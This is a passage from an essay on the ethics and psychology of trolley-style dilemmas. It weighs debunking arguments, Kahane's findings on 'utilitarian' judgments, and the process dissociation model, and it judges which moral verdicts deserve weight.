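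Smart and Hare's explanation of our horror at the sheriff doesn't mention muscles. If the horror comes from a good upbringing, people would feel it whether or not he was right. How far this weakens the evidence is a matter of probabilities. Suppose that before hearing anyone's reaction, we think it as likely as not that the sheriff acts wrongly. If people are 95 per cent likely to be horrified when an act like his is wrong, and 90 per cent likely when it is right, then learning that they are horrified should raise our confidence only from 50 to about 51 per cent:

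**0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 0.51**

If they would be horrified by only 10 per cent of such acts when they are right, our confidence should rise to about 90 per cent. The calculation is sound, but it depends on the chance that people would be horrified by such an act if it were right, which nobody can measure. A similar problem arises with benevolence. Parents also teach children to care about everyone's welfare because that is usually for the best, so people would probably approve of Smart's principle whether or not it holds without exception.

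### Concern for everyone or indifference to harm

Psychologists usually call an answer "utilitarian" if it accepts the sacrifice. Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2015) objected that such an answer doesn't show concern for the greater good. In *‘Utilitarian’ Judgments in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Do Not Reflect Impartial Concern for the Greater Good*, they compared people's verdicts on sacrifices with their other attitudes. People who accepted sacrifices more readily were not more willing to help distant strangers or to make personal sacrifices for others. They tended to score higher on psychopathic traits and to be more lenient about selfish wrongdoing.

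Someone can accept a sacrifice because he is very concerned about the five, or because he doesn't much mind killing the one. A method called *process dissociation*, which Conway and Gawronski (2013) brought to the study of dilemmas, tries to separate the two by adding cases in which the harm does *not* lead to a better outcome. Let r₁ be how often a person rejects harm that would do more good than it costs, and r₂ how often he rejects harm that would not. The model supposes that he follows outcomes with probability U, and that when he doesn't, he rejects the harm simply because it is harm with probability D. So r₁ = (1 − U)D and r₂ = U + (1 − U)D, which gives:

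**U = r₂ − r₁ and D = r₁ ÷ (1 − U)**

For two imaginary people, Anna and Ben, the results might be:

| | r₁ | r₂ | U (follows outcomes) | D (rejects harm as such) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.80 |
| Ben | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.44 |

If Anna and Ben both accept 60 per cent of worthwhile sacrifices, an ordinary trolley study would score them as equally utilitarian. But Anna may hate harming people and care how many are saved, while Ben may also accept half of the pointless harms. By comparing responses to both kinds of harm, Conway, Greene and others (2018) argued that accepting sacrifices partly reflects real moral concern, and that its link with antisocial traits comes largely from people like Ben. The newer CNI model adds a third factor, since some people prefer doing nothing whatever the consequences or the rules.

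The link with antisocial traits may not carry over to behaviour. In the mouse experiment, students with more psychopathic traits approved of sacrifices in hypothetical cases slightly more often, but they were no more likely to press the button that sent the shock to the single mouse. Bostyn and his colleagues inferred that students who pressed it acted out of concern for the greater good. That goes a little beyond the data, since some may have had other reasons, but indifference to suffering doesn't explain most of their choices.

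The link with psychopathy doesn't count against consequentialism, though some critics think it does, because a theory doesn't become false when unpleasant people like one of its results. Kahane's findings give a better reason to doubt that the 51 per cent who would push are consequentialists. The theory also demands a great deal of help for strangers, which the trolley cases don't test. Conway, in *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, gives a more ordinary example, a vaccine that will harm a few people and save many more. In a commentary on his piece, Kahane suggests that the moral dilemmas we care about go far beyond trolleys.

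### Which verdicts survive

The verdict that one may turn the trolley is the most widely shared, but it is also the one that changes when people hear about the footbridge first. It gives little reason to prefer either side, since Foot and most other non-consequentialists also accept that the number of lives matters in that case. It does count against the view that the passer-by must let the five die, and people's verdicts on Loop count against a strict means principle.

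Consequentialists may fairly discount some of the horror at pushing the man. Part of it depends on the use of muscular force, part may be about whom we would trust, and half the public in the largest study didn't share the verdict. They can't discount all of it on these grounds, because researchers who control for force keep finding that people distinguish between harm as a means and harm as a side effect. Nor do the experiments support consequentialism, because people in every country in the study distinguished between cases with the same number of deaths.

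Personal force can't explain the verdict on the judge, who frames a man by giving an order and never touches him. The evidence about who shares that verdict is thin. Doris and Plakias (2008) describe an unpublished experiment in which Chinese participants were less inclined than Americans to condemn officials who framed an innocent man to prevent a riot. So the verdict may be less universal than Foot and McCloskey assumed, and anyone who relies on it needs better surveys. The evidence on Transplant is also thin, because researchers have studied it far less than Footbridge. The use of hands can't be what makes the operation seem wrong, since surgeons cut people open every day without horrifying anyone. To dismiss either verdict, a consequentialist must fall back on Smart and Hare's explanation, which casts just as much doubt on the principle of benevolence.

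Verdicts on cases that turn on fine details deserve the least weight. Kamm's principle depends on judgments about swivel tables, tractors and air currents full of germs, which may seem clear to a philosopher who has spent years on such cases. But if the order in which experts see two simple cases can change what they think about double effect, a judgment about an elaborate variation on a trolley case is a poor reason to prefer one principle to another.
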